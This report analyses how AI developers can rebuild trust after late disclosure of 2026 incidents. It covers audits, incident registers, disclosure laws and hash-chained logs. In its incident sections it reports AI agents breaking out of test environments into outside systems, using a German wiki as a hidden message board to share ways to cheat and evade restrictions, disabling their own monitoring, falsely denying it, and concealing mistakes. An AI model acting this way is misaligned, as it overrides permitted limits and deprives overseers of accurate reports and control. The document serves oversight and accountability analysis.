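# Rebuilding trust in an AI company after concealment: audits, whistleblower hotlines and independent safety boards

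## What AI companies disclosed late, and what they promised afterwards

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of what the public knows about how these models behave comes from the companies themselves, which run the tests, keep the logs and write the reports. Outsiders therefore take on trust many of their safety claims, meaning any statements about what their models can do, how they behave or how well their safeguards work. If a company is found to have hidden, delayed or misstated something, its next safety claim is weaker evidence, even if it is true. Rebuilding trust then depends on whether someone else can check: an outside auditor, an evaluator working inside the company, an employee who can report wrongdoing safely, an independent board committee, a court or a regulator.

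In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI and other developers later disclosed further cases, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times.

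### Not noticing, telling late, misstating and changing course

Public argument about these cases tends to run together four things that differ in what the company knew and when.

If a company fails to notice an incident, its silence is not evidence of dishonesty, though it does cast doubt on any assurance that the company would know if something went wrong. Disclosure is late when the company tells the affected party or the public well after it knew, even if it did not mean to hide the fact. A misstatement is a safety claim that was false or misleading when the company made it, whether or not the company was aware of the error.

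A company that changes a commitment openly is not deceiving anyone. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Critics may object to the change and give less weight to the next pledge, but Anthropic published the new text, and anyone could compare it with the old.

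Concealment, in the strict sense, means knowingly withholding a safety-relevant fact from people who were owed it or had asked for it. A late disclosure or a misstatement may result from concealment, but proving this requires evidence of what particular people knew and intended. Dates alone rarely provide that evidence. If a company announces an incident ten weeks after it happened, outsiders can't tell from the delay whether the company was unaware of the incident or deliberately kept silent.

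### Hugging Face: warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, gives the company's own chronology. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took a compromised internal system offline, and testing resumed two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test.

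Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look again. On 20 July it concluded that its own agents were probably involved and informed Hugging Face, and it told the public on 21 July.

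Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, counted the delay from the attack. Counted from the date OpenAI gives for its own discovery, OpenAI told Hugging Face within hours and everyone else after a day. By those dates, OpenAI mainly failed to notice the attack sooner. But the warnings of May and June show that some people at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages meant. Any rule that sets a disclosure deadline from when a company "becomes aware" has to specify whose awareness counts.

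The early dates also depend on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore starts after the warnings that matter most for judging what the company knew.

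Two claims in OpenAI's first public statement were not plainly false, but they made its monitoring look better than the August technical report supports. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity "internally", while crediting Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. The report supports the first claim only in a narrow sense. The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and the company made the link to Hugging Face by comparing stolen credentials, four days after Hugging Face had gone public. The July statement also described the test environment as "highly isolated", although agents elsewhere in OpenAI's research systems had reached the internet in May.

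### The German wiki: a disputed silence

The most specific allegation of concealment concerns DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers. Beginning in May, OpenAI agents used it as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks and get round restrictions. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits there. Reuters published their findings on 4 September.

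*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it secret while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said it had acted in good faith. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki after the agents' activity, which is consistent with the claim that the company knew earlier but doesn't prove when it found out.

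OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September but did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. The company said it had classified the case as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and not as a security incident like the one at Hugging Face. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

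The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, but that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly. Reports under the code also go to regulators, not the public. OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, had a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally. In practice, OpenAI determined whether it had any duty to report by choosing how to label the incident, and nobody outside the company knew it was making that choice.

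### The cases that followed

On 16 September OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and put files on public websites, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026). The same day, OpenAI published a disclosure framework with deadlines.

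Two cases involving government systems became public the following week. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access in June to a national health data portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI also confirmed unauthorised access to websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department, while attempts on an Education Department site remained under investigation. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a Turkish news report, describes both cases and a third, in which agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and copied them to outside hosting sites. OpenAI said it could not warn those users individually because it had anonymised the images and could no longer match them to accounts.

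In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised test edits, hidden from ordinary readers, and had tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. The agents' millions of automated queries may also have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026).

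The full number of cases is still uncertain. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Prokerala reported in *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, which it had warned could take months, and still considered Hugging Face the most severe case it had found. OpenAI described some of the activity as models using internet access in unintended ways, so a notification does not necessarily mean a break-in.

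Some later disclosures came faster. OpenAI dated one incident to 3 October, discovered another on 6 October, and had published both by about 20 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In each, an agent had weakened monitoring during a routine coding job, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. Both incidents were easier to disclose quickly than a breach of a foreign government's health portal, so they are modest evidence of a change in habit.

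Other developers also had incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had compromised the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had given the models internet access (Nairametrics, *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection*, 2026). According to Anadolu Agency, the disclosure came on 30 July and the earliest test took place in April. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. Meta disclosed in August that a model had reached beyond its test environment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists this incident with Anthropic's four. Google did not confirm an incident in a May test of its Gemini model until September, after a press report.

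| Company and date of event | What happened | When the company knew | When it told whom | Who brought it to light | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from October 2025 | Models hid mistakes, sought credentials and uploaded files in six incidents | Unclear | Public, 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | Late disclosure or failure to notice |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy | Does not apply | Public, on publication | Anthropic | Open change of commitment |
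| Anthropic, from April | Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during tests | Unclear | Public, 30 July (three cases) and September (a fourth) | Anthropic | Late disclosure or failure to notice |
| Google, May | Incident in a test of a Gemini model | Unclear | Public, September | A press report | Late disclosure, if Google knew earlier |
| OpenAI, from May | Agents used a German-language wiki as a message board | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | Public, 5 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | Late disclosure; concealment alleged |
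| OpenAI, June | Agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Date of first notice unclear; public in late September | Albanese announced it | Late disclosure or failure to notice |
| OpenAI, July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | First signs 26 May; own role identified 20 July, according to OpenAI | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July | Hugging Face (the attack); OpenAI (its own role) | Mainly failure to notice |
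| OpenAI, 2026 | Agents accessed US government websites | Unclear | Public in late September | OpenAI confirmed it; first source unclear | Late disclosure or failure to notice |
| Meta, by August | A model reached beyond its test environment | Unclear | Public, August | Meta | Late disclosure or failure to notice |

The third column is the weakest. Where an entry is "unclear", an outsider cannot tell whether the company missed the incident or knew about it and withheld it.

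No row in the table records an established misstatement. California's attorney general alleges one in a lawsuit of 16 November over OpenAI's assurances about secure testing, but no court has tested the allegation (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major developer had identified. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) cites a claim that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. If that is accurate, refusing their request comes closer to concealment than publishing slowly does. In the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concedes slowness but not an intent to hide: "We have not been as fast as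 we would have liked." For the Medicare portal, the US government sites and the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, intent remains unknown.

### The White House Accord

The companies' main joint promise came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The document runs to two pages. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the wording of its four "layers of controls and audits", under which each company undertakes to have:

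1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether those same controls, monitoring and detection work;
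4. an "independent committee of the board of directors" that oversees the work, receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets no deadline for putting the layers in place and no penalty for a company that never does so. It also names no auditor, and Business Standard adds that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine.

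The four layers mostly address one problem from the 2026 cases, the failure to notice. Better monitoring, with a second team checking that it works, might have connected the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. An outside auditor could also expose a misstatement about safeguards, provided its findings are shared outside the company. The four layers do not address late disclosure. Reports go up to the board committee, and the company has no obligation under any of the layers to inform the public, or to tell organisations such as Hugging Face or Medicare that its agents have been inside their systems. OpenAI's disclosure framework and the separate pledges by Altman and Amodei to admit outside evaluators go further, but these too are voluntary promises that the companies can rewrite, as Anthropic rewrote its policy in February.

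## What makes a safety claim believable after a misstatement

A company that has misstated something about safety can apologise, deny the charge or promise to do better. Dishonest companies can say the same things as honest ones, so the words do little to help outsiders tell them apart. Trust researchers have measured how people react to apologies and denials. A short probability calculation helps to answer the separate question of how far people ought to change their minds.

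### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The paper argues that this willingness depends partly on the trusting person's temperament and partly on three qualities they see in the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular field, so people may trust an analyst's calculations but not her handling of customers. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

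Mayer and colleagues wrote about one person trusting another at work, but the AI incidents of 2026 raise the same three kinds of doubt. OpenAI's failure to connect its early warnings before the Hugging Face attack counts against its ability. Slowness in warning affected organisations counts against a developer's benevolence, and the disputed claim that OpenAI knowingly kept quiet about the German wiki concerns its integrity. People can judge these qualities separately, so someone may think a company's engineers are excellent and still not believe what it publishes.

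Their definition also separates trust from cooperation. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate with someone they distrust if outside controls will punish deceit, because they then have little to lose. An audit can similarly give a customer or a government grounds to accept one specific claim, such as that a test environment has no internet access, without first deciding whether the company has a good character.

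### Experiments on apology and denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested how an apology or a denial affects trust after an alleged failure of competence or integrity. In their first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview. The recruiter told the applicant that people at her old firm had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's income. In some versions, they said she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in others, that she did it on purpose. She then either admitted responsibility, apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

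In a second experiment, 444 students watched the same interview and then read a ruling from a state accountancy board, which had audited the applicant's files and found her either guilty or innocent. The table gives the average rating of her integrity on a seven-point scale.

| Accusation | Her response | No ruling (first experiment) | Board finds her guilty | Board finds her innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
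| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 |

When there was no ruling, an apology worked better than a denial if the wrongdoing was put down to ignorance, and a denial worked better if it was described as deliberate. Students' willingness to hire the candidate followed the same pattern, but their ratings of her competence did not. Neither did a general measure of their willingness to take risks with her in the first experiment.

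Kim and colleagues explain the difference between failures of competence and failures of honesty by what people infer from a single act. People assume that competent people sometimes perform badly but incompetent people can't perform well, so they give one success more weight than one failure. But they assume that honest people never cheat, while dishonest people behave honestly when it benefits them or someone is watching. One lie therefore does lasting damage to trust, and one honest act repairs little of it. On this account, a company that has deceived people will regain little trust from a few months of good behaviour.

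Students gave an applicant who had falsely denied deliberate fraud an integrity score of 2.72, and one who had confessed 2.63. They were less willing to hire the liar (2.82 against 4.07), but on most other measures they rated the two about the same. Kim and colleagues warn that this gives guilty people a reason to deny. Since innocent people also deny, a denial is weak evidence that someone is telling the truth.

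When an applicant denied deliberate fraud, students rated her integrity 2.72 if the board found her guilty and 5.30 if it found her innocent. In a pilot study, a different group had rated her 5.11 before hearing of any such accusation, so an outside verdict of innocence restored her standing more or less completely. The students had no reason to doubt the board, however, because nothing they were told suggested that the applicant had chosen it, paid it or edited its ruling.

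*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies in which refusing to confirm or deny an accusation was a poor response, whether the accusation concerned competence or integrity. Like an apology, silence does not dispel the belief that the accused is guilty, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the accused will change.

### From a job applicant to a company

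Findings from experiments in which people judge a job applicant on video may not apply to a company. *How do leaders repair trust?*, a study of the scandal over British politicians' expenses, criticises the few earlier experiments for mostly using undergraduates and stripping the breach of its context. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, give more specific reasons why repairing trust in an organisation is different. People judge an organisation by many sources of evidence, including its managers, rules, culture and reputation, rather than by a single statement. Its failures usually have several causes, so at first nobody may know who was responsible. Employees often have inside knowledge, and outsiders such as regulators and journalists can affect how the repair goes.

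Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, reviewing research on organisations, report that failures of integrity damage trust more than failures of competence do, and that apologies repair less of the damage when integrity has failed. This is the finding that carries over best to AI companies.

The case for denial applies less well to organisations. Gillespie and Dietz do not consider denial credible for an organisation, because a failure on this scale is by definition at least partly its own doing and insiders may expose a false account. Fuoli et al. note that specialists in crisis communication have generally recommended apology, contrary to the experiments on integrity. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared the effect of six approaches on customers and found apology and denial the most effective. This dispute matters less for safety claims, because researchers in this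 field measure whether people feel more trust, and a denial that wins customers back may still be false.

A company's description of its failure deserves more suspicion. In the experiments, the tax return was the same in every version and only the explanation changed. A company therefore has a reason to blame a failure on incompetence, since an apology works well for that kind of failure. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face attack this way, saying its leaders did not understand what the agents' messages meant. That may well be accurate, but a company with something to hide would have given the same explanation.

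Gillespie and Dietz propose four stages of repair: a prompt acknowledgement, an investigation of the causes, reforms based on its findings, and a later evaluation of whether the reforms worked. They distinguish measures that constrain bad conduct, such as monitoring and sanctions, from measures that demonstrate good conduct, such as apologies and compensation. After a failure of integrity they expect constraints to work better, since people discount displays of honesty. They also expect constraints to work better when an organisation adopts them voluntarily, and cite a 2005 study by Nakayachi and Watabe in which voluntary monitoring and sanctions helped restore consumers' trust. Their theory concerns how employees regain trust in their employer, and they did not test it themselves. *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, a later case study by Gillespie,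 Dietz and Lockey, examines a British utility that had committed fraud and manipulated data. It discusses the merits of open investigations, accurate explanations, penance and systemic reform, but one company's recovery can't show which of these restored trust.

### How much a clean audit should change belief

Suppose a company makes a safety claim and an outside auditor examines it. Three quantities determine how much a clean report should persuade an outsider:

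- p is the probability the outsider gives the claim before the audit.
- d is the chance that the auditor detects a false claim.
- r is the chance that such a finding, once made, reaches the public.

If the claim is true, assume that the auditor always gives it a clean report. If it is false, the public learns so with probability d × r, written dr. Otherwise the public sees a clean report, either because the auditor missed the problem or because the finding never came out. A false claim thus gets an apparently clean report with probability 1 − dr. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

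belief after a clean report = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − dr))

The following numbers are illustrative. An undecided outsider starts with p = 0.5. If an auditor catches 60% of false claims but only half of its bad findings become public, dr is 0.3, and the outsider's belief rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 0.59. If the auditor catches 90% of false claims and always publishes, dr is 0.9 and belief rises to 0.91. Someone who has already caught the company in a misstatement might start with p = 0.2, and the same strong audit would raise their belief only to 0.71.

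| What the outsider has | d | r | Belief if p = 0.5 | Belief if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's word alone | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Weak audit, half of bad findings published | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Perfect audit, half of bad findings published | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Weak audit, every bad finding published | 0.6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Strong audit, every bad finding published | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

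The top row covers an apology or a new promise. If honest and dishonest companies are equally likely to make one, it should not change how honest outsiders believe the company is. In practice, a specific promise with a date can raise that belief slightly, because outsiders can later check whether the company kept it.

Because d and r multiply, an auditor's skill cannot make up for secrecy. If half of all bad findings stay private, a clean report from an auditor who never misses anything raises a sceptic's confidence only from p = 0.2 to 0.33. A less capable auditor who publishes everything can do better. A redaction right, the company's contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's public report, can therefore make an audit much less valuable even if the company seldom uses it, because outsiders can't see whether it did.

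The formula also shows roughly how hard it is to recover from a misstatement. Someone whose belief has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 needs a clean report from an audit with dr of at least 0.75 to return to 0.5. To go from 0.2 to 0.9, dr would have to exceed 0.97, which few auditors in any field could promise. Several audits together can raise belief that far, but only if they fail for different reasons. Two auditors who both rely on logs the company selected will miss the same things, so the second clean report adds little to the first.

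Some of the formula's assumptions make an audit seem more informative than it is. It assumes that auditors never fault true claims, though they sometimes do, and that the claim is precise enough to be false. "Highly isolated", OpenAI's phrase for its test environment in July, is hard to audit until someone specifies which connections it rules out. The formula can also undervalue an audit, because it assumes that a suppressed finding looks the same as a clean report. If the company announces in advance that an audit is under way and when the report is due, outsiders can treat a missing report as a warning.

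### When a dishonest company would refuse the audit

A company's decision to accept an audit can also be evidence of its honesty, even before the auditor reports anything. Economists call this a signal, which separates honest companies from dishonest ones if only the honest ones find an audit worth accepting.

Let B be the benefit to the company if people believe it, c the cost of the audit to the company, and F the penalty if the audit publicly exposes a false claim. A dishonest company that volunteers pays c whatever happens. With probability 1 − dr it gets away with the claim and gains B, and with probability dr it loses F. It stays away only if the expected gain is smaller than the expected cost:

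B(1 − dr) < c + drF

An honest company, which always receives a clean report under these assumptions, volunteers as long as B is greater than c.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that being believed is worth 100 to the company, the audit costs 5 and the penalty is 50. Under the weak audit, with dr = 0.3, a dishonest company expects to gain 70 and lose 5 + 15 = 20. It volunteers, so outsiders learn nothing from its willingness to take part. Under the strong audit, with dr = 0.9, it expects to gain 10 and lose 5 + 45 = 50, so it doesn't volunteer. For the weak audit to deter it too, the penalty would have to exceed about 217, more than twice the value of being believed.

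This qualifies what Gillespie and Dietz write about voluntary measures. People may give a company credit for inviting an auditor in, but it deserves that credit only if a company with something to hide would have refused. Volunteering for a weak audit with no penalty is close to making another promise. If the law requires audits, accepting one no longer signals that a company has nothing to hide, but the requirement also reaches companies that would have refused. The belief formula still applies to their reports.

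The condition has a more serious limit for AI companies, because it deters only a company that knows its claim is false. On OpenAI's own account, its staff did not realise what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack. A company in that position would have volunteered for an audit despite a large penalty, believing its claim to be true. Only an auditor able to find what the company had missed would have helped. Heavy penalties may also do harm if they depend on what a company knew, because they give it a reason not to look too closely.

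### Five tests for an outside check

Any way of checking a company's claims, whether an audit, a hotline or a board committee, can fail at five points. Four follow from the quantities above, and the fifth concerns what happens after a finding.

1. Access: can the checker reach the systems, records and staff that would reveal a false claim? Without access, d is low however skilled the checker is. The METR and Redwood Research review of the Hugging Face attack, which covered only one week in July, had little chance of exposing an error in OpenAI's account of May and June.

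2. Independence: can the checker look for bad news and report it without risking its income or its next contract? An auditor that depends on the company may search less hard, which lowers d, or soften what it finds, which lowers r. Outsiders seldom see either happen. They have to judge from who chose the auditor, who pays it and who can dismiss it.

3. Publication: do findings reach the people who rely on the claim, in a form the company cannot change? This is r. A report that goes only to the board may lead to repairs, but it gives the public no new reason to believe anything.

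4. Power to act: can someone outside the management team stop or change the work when a finding is bad? The formula covers one claim at one moment, while a developer keeps training models and altering its safeguards. An auditor can be right, and publish, and still watch a dangerous test continue. Without power to act, an accurate report tells people about a risk that nobody has to reduce.

5. Consequences: does the company lose more from a false claim than it gains from being believed? In the example above, with a penalty of 50, a dishonest company stays away once dr passes about 0.63. With no penalty at all, it would volunteer for any audit with less than a 95% chance of publicly exposing it.

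## Incident registers and records that outsiders can check

An auditor can examine only what somebody wrote down. An incident register is a running record of safety failures, kept so that outsiders can tell if someone later removes or changes an entry. Its usefulness depends on what goes into it, who labels each case and who can close it.

### From first alert to closed case

Staff should open an entry when they notice a possible warning sign, such as a monitoring alert, an agent using a password it was never given, or a complaint from outside, even if they haven't yet agreed on what it means. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists automated monitoring, employees and users as the sources of possible incidents under OpenAI's own plan. A register that includes only confirmed harm leaves out the warnings an auditor most needs. At OpenAI, a register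 would have listed the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face attack beside the warning from May, and recorded who let the test continue and why.

Someone then classifies the case, and the label usually determines who hears about it, as it did with the German wiki. OpenAI also defended its silence there by saying that the activity resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). That is a poor reason to leave a case out of a register. A repeat may show that an earlier fix failed, so each one needs its own entry. If staff later change a label, the old one should stay visible. Nobody should be able to close a case if closing it allows their own project to continue.

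Each entry should also record when the event happened, when someone first noticed it, when the company classified it and when it told anyone. With only the first and last dates, an outsider could not tell slow detection from slow disclosure. OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 9 August as the discovery date of the most recent, 9 July for another and 25 May for at least three more, so disclosure came about five to sixteen weeks after discovery. The earliest incident happened in October 2025. If it was among those found in May, OpenAI took seven months to notice it and almost four more to disclose it.

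Omissions are harder to find than delays. Numbering entries in sequence shows whether someone has removed one, but not whether an incident was never entered. To find unrecorded incidents, an auditor has to compare the register with records kept for other purposes, such as network logs, repair tickets and letters to affected organisations. An auditor can also stage harmless incidents without warning staff and count how many reach the register.

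An auditor can roughly estimate how many incidents are missing from a register by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose a register has 40 entries for one quarter. The auditor searches the network logs separately and finds 20 incidents, 10 of which are in the register. Since the register includes half of the incidents the auditor found, it probably includes about half of all incidents, which puts the total near 80. This estimate assumes that the register and the auditor's search are independent. In practice, conspicuous incidents tend to turn up in both, so the real total is probably higher.

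### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

Under the framework OpenAI published on 16 September, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. Investigators then assess what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. They place the case on one of three tracks:

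- "Ready for disclosure" cases need little further work, and OpenAI aims to publish them within six business days.
- Cases that need a "minor investigation" have a target of 12 business days.
- Cases that need a "larger investigation" have no fixed timetable.

Senior safety and alignment leaders at OpenAI decide whether a case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Fried and Sabin report that an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Everyone involved in these decisions works for OpenAI. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

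The slow track will generally take complex cases involving third parties. The Hugging Face, German wiki and Australian Medicare portal cases fit that description, so the deadlines would probably not have applied to the cases that most damaged trust in OpenAI. The company may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but it does not promise to. It also allows security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations to delay the details. It described its first six reports as an initial set, not a full account of the cases it knew about.

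There is little evidence yet on whether OpenAI has met its targets, because two cases are too few to judge by. In these October cases, where agents weakened monitoring, OpenAI published one at most about 12 business days after the event and the other at most about 10 business days after discovery. Those times would meet the target for minor investigations but might miss the six-day target, and OpenAI decides which target applies. To check its performance, outsiders would need to know when each case was flagged, which target applied and when it was published, with cases still open included.

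### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

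A break-in that injures nobody and does limited damage could qualify only under the deception provision, and a company could argue that the risk was too small. As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act has a similar trigger but a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. According to The Next Web, it also sets limits of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code asks signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years.

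| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | The public | OpenAI decides what to withhold | None |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
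| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty on the developer to publish | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | AI Office and national authorities | Regulators must protect confidential information | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

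OpenAI's framework covers far more kinds of behaviour than the laws do and makes the result public, but it carries no penalty if OpenAI stays silent. The laws do penalise silence, but the reports go to officials, so someone deciding whether to believe a company's safety claims would seldom see them. A confidential report still gives a regulator a dated copy that the company cannot later rewrite, and an auditor with access to both that copy and the company's own register could compare them.

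### Exposing a deleted entry

Cryptography offers the same protection without giving the regulator a readable copy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even a comma in the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

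A company can make a hash commitment by writing an incident report, giving the report's hash to a regulator and keeping the report itself private. If the company hands over the report a year later, the regulator computes the hash again and compares the two hashes to check that the report hasn't changed. The company should add a long random number to the report before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the text of a short report and use the hash to confirm the guess.

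An append-only log extends this to a whole register. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every entry in the register. In a toy version, a number stands for the text of each entry. Adding an entry means multiplying the previous hash by 37, adding the entry's number and keeping the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Number | Hash in the original log | Hash after deleting the June entry |
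|---|---|---|---|
| May: agents exchange messages | 12 | 012 | 012 |
| June: alert during a test | 45 | 489 | – |
| July: system taken offline | 30 | 123 | 474 |
| July: break-in found | 8 | 559 | 546 |

Suppose the company gave an auditor the hash 559 in July and later deleted the June entry. When the auditor recalculates the log, the last hash is 546 instead of 559, which shows that the log has changed but not which entry. If the company had deposited a hash after every entry, the auditor could trace the change to June because 489 would be missing from the recalculated log.

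The toy log is easy to forge, because the company could also change the last number from 8 to 21 and the log would end in 559 again. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a replacement.

Real logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree. The company can then prove that an entry is in the log without showing the others. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. Web browsers rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

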